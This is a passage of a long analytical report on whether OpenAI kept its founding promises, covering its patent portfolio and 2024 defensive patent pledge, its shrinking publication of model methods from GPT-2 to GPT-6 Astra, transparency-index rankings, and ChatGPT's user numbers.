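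PatentVest also seems to have been wrong about how OpenAI got the Rain patents. It wrote that OpenAI acquired the whole company in 2024, but according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*, the acquisition failed and OpenAI bought patents afterwards. The launch post said "our patents", which would ordinarily include patents OpenAI bought.

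The registered owner of the patents is OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating company. The non-profit made the promise, so it is less clear who now has to keep it. But the non-profit still controls the business, and could presumably tell the company to license the patents to everyone.

Most of OpenAI's own applications cover features its customers can see. PatentVest found that OpenAI applied for a patent on Canvas, its writing tool, three days before releasing it. Four patents on the video generator Sora have a priority date one day before OpenAI announced the product. PatentVest suggests that OpenAI patents so many features and so few methods because competitors can copy a visible feature, while a training method can stay secret. The launch post promised to share patents but made no promise about trade secrets, so OpenAI could keep its most valuable methods secret without breaking its promise about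 patents.

A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, which also qualifies the word "world" in OpenAI's promise. GreyB counted 115 filings in the United States, two at the European Patent Office and one in South Korea. A developer who works and sells only in India could probably use most of these inventions without OpenAI's permission, but the many developers who want American customers would need it.

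### Publishing without patenting

OpenAI published some of its best-known research, including its work on how models improve with size and on learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. PatentVest found no patents on either. Publishing a method without patenting it is more generous than sharing a patent, because the method is free for everyone to use. Nobody else can patent it later, since an invention has to be new to qualify, though others may still patent an improvement.

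An inventor can publish a method and still patent it. American law allows inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, and they can also apply first and publish later. In December 2024 OpenAI published *Deliberative alignment*, about training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. IPqwery lists a patent filing by OpenAI on "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies", so PatentVest's claim that the portfolio contains nothing on alignment (making models behave as intended) is out of date at best. Anybody can read about the method for free, but if OpenAI gets the patent, American developers may need OpenAI's permission to use it.

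### Two of the patents

A patent has a long description of the invention and a set of numbered claims that define what the owner can stop others from doing. Someone infringes a claim only by doing everything it lists. The claims are usually much narrower than the description, but PatentVest read mostly the descriptions.

In *Using machine learning to train and use a model to perform automatic interface actions*, patent US11887367B1, Ecoffet, Baker and colleagues describe a way to teach a computer to use a mouse and keyboard. The internet has plenty of videos of people using computers, but the videos rarely include a record of each click and key press. Paying people to add one would be extremely expensive. PatentVest describes the solution in these steps:

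1. Train a labelling model on a modest amount of video for which the clicks and key presses are known. The model can look at later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes it easier to guess what the user did.
2. Use this model to add guessed actions to a huge amount of unlabelled video.
3. Train another model on the result. This one learns to act from earlier frames alone, because it cannot see the future when it operates a real computer.

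Going by the abstract and PatentVest's description, the patent would stop a competitor from using this procedure in the United States without permission. The procedure is quite a useful way to build a computer-using AI, but a competitor could probably avoid the patent by recording every click by hand or letting its model learn by trial and error.

The other example is a much broader OpenAI patent application on text editing, which was still pending when the pledge appeared. One of its claims covers a system that receives a text and an instruction, and uses a language model to replace part of the text as instructed. If the patent office granted that claim as written, it would cover nearly every AI writing assistant. Dennis Crouch, a law professor who writes about patents, examined the application and saw no fundamentally new technology behind the claim.

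OpenAI cannot enforce a claim that is only pending, and examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before granting a patent. However, OpenAI already owns a granted patent on text editing, US11983488B1. PatentVest describes a more specific system in that patent, which retains a document's key facts over a series of edits.

### The pledge of October 2024

Nearly nine years after the launch post, OpenAI explained how it would treat its patents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the statement to 11 October 2024. The statement is now on OpenAI's website as *Our approach to patents* (2025), dated 4 February 2025. Its main sentence matches the one lawyers quoted in October word for word, so the new date does not reflect a change to the pledge itself.

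The statement is two short paragraphs long. The table takes the important phrases in order.

| Words of the pledge | Ordinary meaning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "We support the efforts of others" | OpenAI welcomes other AI developers | It gives them no permission to use a patent |
| "only use our patents defensively" | OpenAI will not start a patent fight | It does not define "defensively" |
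| "threaten or assert a claim" | The pledge no longer protects someone who makes a legal demand | The claim need not be about patents, so a copyright demand might count |
| "initiate a proceeding" | The same applies to someone who starts a case | This might include asking the patent office to cancel an OpenAI patent |
| "help someone else in such activities against us" | The same applies to an opponent's allies | An expert witness might count as an ally |
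| "engage in activities that harm us or our users" | The same applies to someone who does damage | The harm need not be illegal, serious or deliberate |

A promise to use patents defensively already allows OpenAI to use its patents against anyone who sues it. The exceptions go further, because OpenAI makes the promise only "so long as" the other party does none of the listed things. If the party does one of them, the pledge no longer limits OpenAI to defence. The text includes no time limit, so it is unclear whether a company that settles a dispute with OpenAI regains its protection.

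The exception for harm is the broadest. The earlier exceptions involve legal disputes, which a developer can mostly avoid, but harm to OpenAI or any of its hundreds of millions of users can happen in the ordinary course of business.

A small company might sell a writing assistant that uses a method covered by OpenAI's text-editing patent, without ever having sued OpenAI, threatened it or helped anyone who did. If 10,000 people canceled $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions to switch to that assistant, OpenAI would lose $2.4 million a year in revenue.

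If "harm" means wrongful harm, such as fraud or a cyberattack, the pledge still protects the company, because taking customers from a competitor is legal. If it means any damage, OpenAI's lost revenue would count, and OpenAI could sue without breaking the pledge or having to argue that the suit was defensive.

There is some support for the narrower reading. OpenAI begins by supporting other people's "use and development of AI model technology", and it would be strange to withdraw that support from competitors once they succeed. The other exceptions involve hostile acts, which suggests that this one does too. But the text also allows the broader reading, so relying on the narrower one would be a considerable risk for the small company. On the broader reading, the pledge mostly protects people OpenAI has little reason to sue.

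Under a free licence open to everyone, the company could use the method and keep all 10,000 customers. Such a licence is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "shared with the world".

### Is the pledge worth anything?

The law firm MBHB called the pledge a "paper tiger". Its lawyers thought OpenAI could treat competition as harm, and perhaps even criticism. They added that a rival might be harming OpenAI's users if its model gave false answers to customers the two companies shared. The point about competition is strong, but the one about criticism is weaker in practice, because critics would risk a patent suit only if they also used one of the patented inventions.

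Crouch raised similar questions about "defensively" and "harm", and compared the pledge with one IBM made in 2005. IBM irrevocably promised not to assert 500 specific patents against open-source software. OpenAI listed no patents and did not rule out changing its mind. Crouch also thought OpenAI had few patents to share at the time. In October 2024, MBHB found only 11 US patents granted to OpenAI, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone. That objection is somewhat weaker now because OpenAI's holdings have grown a good deal since.

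Critics also doubt that the pledge binds OpenAI. MBHB argued that a statement on a website is "an aspiration, not an obligation", and that OpenAI could rewrite or withdraw it at any time. A company that bought the patents from OpenAI would probably not have to honour it either. Shubha Ghosh, who directs an intellectual-property institute at Syracuse University, was more cautious, saying in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that it was not clear whether the pledge had legal backing. He added that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts, and that it would temporarily lose credibility if it broke the pledge.

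MBHB was probably too definite about the law. Under a doctrine called equitable estoppel, American courts can stop a patent owner from suing someone who reasonably relied on its assurances and would be harmed if it broke them. Our small company's difficulty would be showing that it was reasonable to rely on a pledge with such a broad exception.

The UK High Court has considered a comparable promise, rather than dismissing it as publicity, in a dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025), a law journal article, describes this as the first time a court analysed whether such pledges are enforceable and how to interpret them. But the article also concludes that the broad conditions and lack of time limits in OpenAI's pledge affect whether anyone could enforce it, and make it hard for outsiders to rely on it. An English decision would also not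 bind an American court.

There is a reasonable case for putting some conditions on the pledge. If OpenAI gave up its patents completely, it would have none to use against a competitor that sued it. The possibility of a countersuit gives both companies a reason to settle, often by licensing their patents to each other. Even a pledge with doubtful legal force makes it embarrassing for OpenAI to sue a small developer.

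But OpenAI could protect itself with a much narrower condition, and has done so elsewhere. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Willison, 2025). The licence includes free permission to use patents that the released work would otherwise infringe. Users lose this permission if they sue claiming that the work infringes a patent, but not if they only compete for OpenAI's customers.

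The Apache licence is the closest OpenAI has come to sharing patents in the way readers of its launch post expected, but it applies only to what OpenAI releases under it. It does not permit developers to build a different product with OpenAI's inventions. No known licence covers the rest of OpenAI's patents. OpenAI has at most partly kept its promise, since the launch post mentioned no exceptions.

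### OpenAI in court

OpenAI's conduct has been better than the wording of its pledge. As of 20 July 2026, PatentVest found no patent suit started by OpenAI and no programme to charge others for licences. An analysis by the patent firm Lumenci, which counted fewer patents (58), also found no litigation over them. No such suit has come to light as of December 2026. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its patents aggressively, although a company can threaten competitors privately without going to court.

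Other patent owners have sued OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued it in Texas over five patents on technologies such as personalised search and content generation. The company wants royalties and extra damages for deliberate infringement, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026). In November Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware. Antena 3's *Anthropic și OpenAI sunt date în judecată*, relaying Reuters, reports that this case also involves five patents, which two inventors applied for in 2015 and 2016.

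Bloomberg Law reported in 2024 that attorneys thought the pledge might be preparation for suits like these. But OpenAI's patents would be of limited use against a company that only owns patents, because it would have no products for OpenAI to accuse of infringement in return.

Apple is a different sort of opponent because it sells many products. It sued OpenAI in July 2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets, so OpenAI could have responded with patent claims without breaking even the strictest version of its pledge. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* describes allegations about trade secrets, pressure on suppliers and limits on hiring, but mentions no patent claim.

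PatentVest thinks OpenAI may reconsider its pledge if it goes public, since shareholders would want it to earn money from everything it owns. The pledge doesn't stop OpenAI from adopting a new policy.

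## Has OpenAI gone on publishing its research?

OpenAI still publishes research, but since 2023 it has withheld most of what another laboratory would need to rebuild its best models. In the launch post, OpenAI promised only to strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code". It can fairly argue that it kept that promise for years, and perhaps still does. The argument is weaker if one also counts its public statements soon afterwards, including an assurance that it would not keep information private for its own benefit.

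### What can a laboratory release?

A laboratory that has trained a model can release four main things, and each is useful to outsiders in a different way:

- A paper explains the method and reports the results. Other researchers can learn from it, but they have to repeat the work and pay for the computers themselves.
- Code is the program that trains the model or runs it. It saves other programmers a lot of time, though they still need data and computing power to get a working model out of it.
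- Model weights let anyone with suitable hardware run the model and adapt it without asking the developer.
- Details of the data and training include what text the model learned from, how many chips the developer used and for how long. Outsiders need them to reproduce a model, or to check whether it had already seen the questions in a test.

The launch post did not mention weights or training details. This mattered less in 2015, because many deep-learning models were small enough for a university group to retrain from a good paper. Once training a leading model cost millions of dollars, few readers could do that, and the weights became the most valuable thing to publish.

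In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman described the early plan as very simple: "Like the plan was to put out research papers." He added that OpenAI had no product and no idea for one. The promise to encourage publishing was easy to make at that stage.

### The founders' early reservations

The founders discussed publishing less within a month of the launch. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the released e-mails wrote to Musk to warn him about his recent interviews. The sender said that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might well increase the danger, and linked to the Slate Star Codex essay. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

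Sutskever took seriously the essay's argument that, if AI could improve very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk's entire reply, five minutes later, was "Yup" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

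By Sutskever's definition, OpenAI could keep its name and publish nothing, as long as it shared the benefits. Most people had understood the name differently, and Sutskever was one of the two people who had signed the launch post three weeks earlier. His e-mail was a quick reply to a forwarded message, so it is a little risky to treat it as settled policy. But the collection contains no objection from Altman or Brockman, and Brockman soon expressed a similar view.

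In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman showed Musk a draft answer. He wrote that giving away the research was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also wrote that OpenAI would give away the *benefits* of its research in every case. Musk thought this sounded good.

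Brockman's answer is more careful than Altman's remark to Levy three months earlier that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. It is also milder than Sutskever's e-mail. Brockman wrote only about not sharing dangerous technology *immediately*, which suggests a delay, and he did not mention recruitment.

OpenAI then put the reservation on its own website. An early page about its mission is undated but probably from late 2016 or 2017, since it gives a full-time staff of 60 and uses "safe AGI" where the June 2016 statement had "safe AI". On that page OpenAI said it shared its work through papers at top conferences, open-source tools and blog posts, and added, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the long term, however, it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

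This is a much firmer commitment than anything about publishing in the launch post. It allows OpenAI to keep secrets for one kind of reason but not for another. Unlike the launch post, it covers information in general, so it would apply to weights and training data as well as papers.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its AI research. But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter does not include the assurance about private benefit, though OpenAI committed in it to minimising conflicts of interest and said it expected to need "substantial resources". A year later, it set up the company that could take investors' money.

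### What came out with each model

The table shows what OpenAI released with its early tools and main language models. A blog post or technical report counts as a paper if OpenAI published nothing fuller.

| Release | Paper | Code | Weights | Data and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym and Universe, 2016 | Yes | Yes | None to release | None to release |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes | Only for running a small version | Smallest version only | Described, but dataset withheld |
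| GPT-2, November 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Described, with part of the dataset |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | No | No | Described, but dataset withheld |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Technical report | No | No | Almost nothing |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Model card | Code for running it | Yes | Dataset withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Launch post with test results | No | No | Dataset withheld |

Gym and Universe were tools for researchers rather than models. Gym was a collection of small tasks for training and comparing programs that learn by trial and error. Universe did something similar on a larger scale, with games, websites and other ordinary software. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, announced Universe in his newsletter while the staff were at the NIPS conference in December 2016. Giving the tools away was consistent with the launch post and cost OpenAI little, since it had no plans to sell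 them.

The table also shows that OpenAI became less open, but not steadily. It released the full GPT-2 model after nine months and released weights again in 2025. The last column shows the more lasting change. OpenAI published a good deal about how it made GPT-3 but very little about how it made GPT-4.

### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

OpenAI first held back a language model, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more, sometimes very convincingly, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

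Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues explained in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that they would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse. They published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. They did say that they had chosen the web pages for the dataset by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had voted for.

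OpenAI quoted its Charter's forecast and wondered whether it was beginning to come true. It called the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model on their own, so withholding it would at best limit how many could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss the problem.

OpenAI then released the model in stages:

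1. In February 2019 it released a version with 117 million parameters.
2. In May it released one with 345 million and gave the two larger versions to partners who studied misuse and security. It also published about 250,000 samples of text from each version, along with part of the original training data.
3. In August it released a version with 774 million parameters. Its outside partners by then included the University of Texas at Austin, which was studying whether one could detect the model's output statistically, and the University of Oregon, which was testing for bias, as OpenAI reported in a six-month review.
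4. In November it released the full model, with code and weights.

The staged release produced some evidence about the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version released in August scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it admitted it could not know about every threat.

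Many researchers thought the secrecy was unnecessary. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, described the arguments on Twitter and Reddit. Altman has since come to a similar view. He told Stratechery that GPT-2 was probably "totally safe" and that he regretted some of OpenAI's language, which people had taken for hype and fear-mongering. In April 2026, Altman (2026) called the fear about the weights "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*, though he thought it had taught OpenAI to release systems gradually and learn from each step.

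GPT-2 is nonetheless the best example of OpenAI withholding something for the reason it had announced in advance. It gave a safety reason, described what it was keeping back, asked outsiders to test the danger, and released the model when they found little. Money was probably not the main motive, even though OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, while it was still withholding the largest version. A company mainly interested in selling GPT-2 would hardly have given that version away in November.

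### GPT-3 and the need for income

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described the text it was trained on, but the company did not release the model itself. On 11 June it announced that developers could buy access through an API, a service that lets their programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive a reply. TechTalks saw this as a clear sign that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company.

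OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing its models. The API would bring in money for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few small businesses could have run them on their own machines. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API, but could not take back weights it had published. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it therefore felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time.

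All three reasons are sensible, but they differ in how much secrecy they justify. The model's size is a good reason to offer an API, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have offered an API and released the weights too. Concern about misuse does justify withholding them, at least for a while. In a later submission to a US government agency, OpenAI described GPT-3 as far more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark, so the reassuring results from GPT-2 did not settle whether GPT-3 would be misused.

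If misuse had been the main concern, though, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-3's weights once they no longer posed much extra danger. It does not appear to have done so, even after releasing the weights of far more capable models in 2025. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought an obsolete model was worth releasing. But in 2020 the need for income was a strong reason to keep the weights private, whether or not they were dangerous.

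This was the first time OpenAI publicly gave money as a reason for withholding a main model. It is debatable whether this broke the assurance about private benefit. OpenAI would argue that the income paid for research meant to benefit everyone, and that its investors' profits were still capped. But those investors also stood to gain, and the early mission page included no exception for secrets that helped fund OpenAI.

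### GPT-4 and competition

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) when it launched GPT-4 that March. The report covers the model's test results and limitations at length but says very little about how OpenAI made it. It states that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict text, then improved it with human feedback.

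OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, hardware, amount of computing, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It would not even give the model's size, which it had published for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It planned to share more details with outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". Their advice might improve its decisions, but other scientists would still be unable to check the work or build on it.

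OpenAI did not separate its two reasons for secrecy. Safety is a good reason to withhold the weights, because people could remove the safeguards from a model running on their own computers. It is a weaker reason to hide the number of parameters, which would not help a scammer write e-mails. Technical details could help a careless rival build a similar model sooner, the danger Alexander had described with Dr Amoral. But they would also help a careful rival, and a business would want to hide them from both.

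Sutskever told The Verge that week that the safety reason was "not yet as salient" as the competitive one, though he expected that to change. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. That is hard to reconcile with his 2016 e-mail, in which he had called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, though he may have meant that the time for it had passed.

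OpenAI mentioned competition again in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It showed users only a summary of that reasoning. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman later said that OpenAI had "good reasons" for hiding the reasoning, but that doing so had left room for a competitor. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed its model's reasoning publicly in January 2025, and people were fascinated.

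### Why did OpenAI release weights again?

DeepSeek also let anybody download its model. That month Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune (2025). In March, when Stratechery's interviewer suggested that OpenAI should make its own models freely available, Altman replied, "Yeah, I think we should do that."

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their Apache license lets companies use and change them, even in commercial products. OpenAI published a model card, a document about a model's design, test results and risks, but not the training data. GPT-5, the flagship model it released the same month, remained closed.

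The timing suggests that competition strongly influenced the decision. Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, told Fortune that value was moving from models to the products that companies build around them. With an open-weight model, OpenAI could reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. A bank, for instance, might prefer to keep confidential records on its own machines. Altman predicted that all but the most advanced models would soon become cheap commodities, and thought a website with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model.

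So competition gave OpenAI a reason to hide how it made GPT-4 and later a reason to give away the weights of gpt-oss. Researchers can still do things with gpt-oss that they cannot do with a closed model, such as examine its internal workings. But a company that releases weights for commercial reasons may stop when those reasons disappear, and OpenAI has made no general promise to keep releasing them.

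Altman also argued that secrecy achieved less once other companies had released strong models. If the technology was going to spread everywhere, he said, it hardly mattered whose model did the harm. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2, when it took into account how easily others could build something like it. Altman still expected big risks in the future, but thought it fair to say that OpenAI had been too conservative in the past.

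The case for keeping weights private is much stronger for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its own safety rules. Anyone who had the weights could try to remove the limits OpenAI has placed on the public version. The founders' reservation about dangerous technology plainly applies here, even if OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping the model to itself.

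### How does OpenAI compare with other developers?

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to measure openness more systematically. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclose the size of the training data or let outsiders test for risks. The index covers only disclosure about one main model per company, so a laboratory could publish many excellent papers on other subjects and still score badly.

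In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4, compared with 54 for the best company and an average of 37, according to Fortune (2023). It scored above average despite the secrecy of the technical report because many of the questions were about risks, policies and how customers use a model, on which OpenAI disclosed more. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, still singled the company out in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) as one that had openly stated it would not be transparent, despite having "open" in its name.

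In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and gave the company 14 points fewer than in 2024. Among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI had fallen from second place to second-to-last, ahead of only Meta.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI scored lowest on questions about how it makes its models. It earned at most 3 of 34 points for questions on data, computing, methods and cost, and none for basic information about the model, such as size and architecture. OpenAI began withholding these same details with GPT-4.

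The 14-point drop exaggerates how much OpenAI changed in a year, because the researchers had made the test harder, with 55 completely new questions and only 9 that stayed the same. Most other companies also lost points, and the average fell from 58 to 40. The ranking is better evidence because all six companies faced the new questions, but it does not count the gpt-oss models of August 2025 because the researchers chose each company's flagship as of that May.

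OpenAI can fairly say that its strongest competitors are secretive too. Stanford University (2025) pointed out that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google published one for Gemini 2.5 very late. OpenAI also prepared its own report for the index, while six of the 13 companies left the researchers to search for the information. But Anthropic, its closest rival, disclosed more than OpenAI did. The only things OpenAI disclosed that Anthropic didn't were a programme that pays people for finding bugs and a policy on how long to keep customers' data.

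IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, which shows that a large company can answer nearly all of these questions. But IBM does not sell any of the most advanced models, so it has less to lose if its answers help rivals. Wan and colleagues suspect that the leading American developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn a very good one. All five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle, including OpenAI.

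### More about results, less about methods

With GPT-4, OpenAI began publishing long system cards, which describe what a model can do, what dangers the testers found and what the company did about them. These can be very useful to governments and worried customers. Publishing them also fits the Charter, in which OpenAI predicted that sharing safety research would become more important as it published less of its other work.

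But a system card is a company's account of its own product. To check the results, outsiders need the test questions and the exact procedure, and Wan and colleagues found that developers in general disclosed too little of either. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. If the training data included the test questions, a high score is much weaker evidence of the model's ability, and only the developer has the data to check.

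On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such a check might contain errors.

Mathematicians can use these results without knowing anything about the model, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. For them this is publishing in the fullest sense, and on a huge scale. AI researchers get much less from it, because the manuscripts show what the model can do but not how to build another one. OpenAI's research in 2015 was about AI, so readers of the launch post would naturally have expected its researchers to publish their methods as well as the model's results.

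### Are OpenAI's researchers free to publish?

The promise in the launch post was about researchers, so the experience of OpenAI's researchers matters at least as much as the list of models. They still publish. The deliberative alignment paper, for instance, is the kind of safety research OpenAI promised in its Charter to share.

Some former employees have described limits on publishing, however. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who helped write the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and its May update, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that it was hard to publish on every subject he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on publication and thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but they had become too much for him.

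His account is credible partly because it is mild. He had no obvious wish to embarrass OpenAI, and he was complaining about the effect of a review process he largely understood. But he worked on policy, where a paper can annoy governments and customers, so his experience may not be typical for researchers who design training methods.

In December 2025, Wired cited four people who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. It also reported that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after concluding that it was hard to publish good work there. OpenAI disputed this and said it had only widened the economics team's remit. Most of the sources were anonymous, and a researcher whose paper has met with objections may not be the best judge of it. If the sources were right, though, OpenAI would have been holding back research to avoid bad news about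 its product, not for safety or to protect technical secrets.

A few cases cannot show how often OpenAI delays or blocks a paper, and the company publishes no figures on this. They do suggest that researchers in some parts of the organisation are no longer "strongly encouraged" to publish. Most people would not use that phrase for having to get approval from several departments, even if the approval may well be granted.

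### Did the founders foresee it?

OpenAI's best defence is that it always expected to become less open. In March 2024 it published Sutskever's e-mail and Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk had agreed to this at the time. The defence is strong against Musk, because Sutskever had told him clearly that OpenAI might stop sharing its science.

It is much weaker against anyone who was not on the e-mail. The table lists the reasons OpenAI and its founders gave for withholding work, and who could have known about them.

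| Date | Statement | Reasons for holding back | Who could read it then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever's e-mail | Safety | The founders |
| March 2016 | Brockman's draft for Wired | Safety | Musk and his assistant, before it went to the magazine |
| Probably 2016 or 2017 | Mission page | Safety, but never private benefit | Everyone |
| 2018 | Charter | Safety and security | Everyone |
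| February 2019 | GPT-2 announcement | Misuse | Everyone |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 questions and answers | Income, running costs, misuse | Everyone |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 report | Competition, safety | Everyone |

The recruits and donors of December 2015 could not have known of the founders' private reservations, but they could learn before 2024 that openness had limits. Brockman wrote his answer for a journalist in March 2016, so he was evidently willing to acknowledge those limits publicly within four months of the launch, and the website carried the same reservation soon afterwards. Anyone who joined after the Charter had fair warning. Only the remark about recruitment stayed private for eight years.

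The reasons in the third column are a larger problem for the defence. Every reservation up to 2019 was about safety or security, and on its mission page OpenAI expressly ruled out secrecy for private benefit. OpenAI first cited income as a reason in 2020 and competition in 2023. The founders foresaw that OpenAI would hold back dangerous technology, but they did not tell the public that it would also hide its methods from competitors.

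OpenAI could reply that safety and competition are hard to separate. In its Charter, it worried about a race that left no time for safety, and believed it had to stay at the front of the field to have any influence. On that view, a secret that keeps OpenAI ahead also protects the public, and the money it earns pays for safety research. This argument has some merit, but nearly any commercial secret would pass such a test, so the assurance about private benefit would have ruled out almost nothing. OpenAI also listed competition separately from safety in the GPT-4 report, which it had no need to do if it thought they were the same.

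Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no promise to publish research, though he did promise that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The early page and the Charter set a higher standard, under which OpenAI would publish by default and explain its exceptions. It met that standard with GPT-2 and partly with GPT-3. Since GPT-4 it has kept its methods secret by default, although its researchers still publish papers, blog posts and code, the three things the launch post named.

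## Has the technology been broadly and evenly distributed?

In the launch post, the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". An enormous number of people now use OpenAI's products every week, but those who pay get better AI. OpenAI keeps control of nearly everything it makes, and outsiders can no longer learn how it makes its best models. How much that control matters depends on what the founders were trying to achieve, and OpenAI and its critics disagree about this.

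### More than a billion users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September or October 2026, according to OpenAI announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If each user is a different person, 1.2 billion is about one in seven people alive.

TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini had a billion monthly users in August 2026, and that Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. ChatGPT's lead is larger than it looks, because its users are counted weekly. Someone who asks one question a month is included in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals.

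Most people use ChatGPT for free. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI has more than 100 million paying customers, including those on business plans. That is about one user in twelve. In August, OpenAI gave free accounts unlimited text conversations, a model called GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button that makes the model spend longer on a hard question. Plus and Pro subscribers got a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

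For everyday questions, the free model, Luna, may be nearly as good as Sol. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* gives results from OpenAI's own tests, in which Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than an older model and Sol roughly 68% fewer. If both figures come from the same questions, Luna would make 38 errors for every 100 the older model made, and Sol about 32. Luna also cost developers a fifth as much as Sol when it came out in July, and OpenAI soon cut its price by 80%, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). That made Luna's price one twenty-fifth of Sol's, unless Sol's price changed too.

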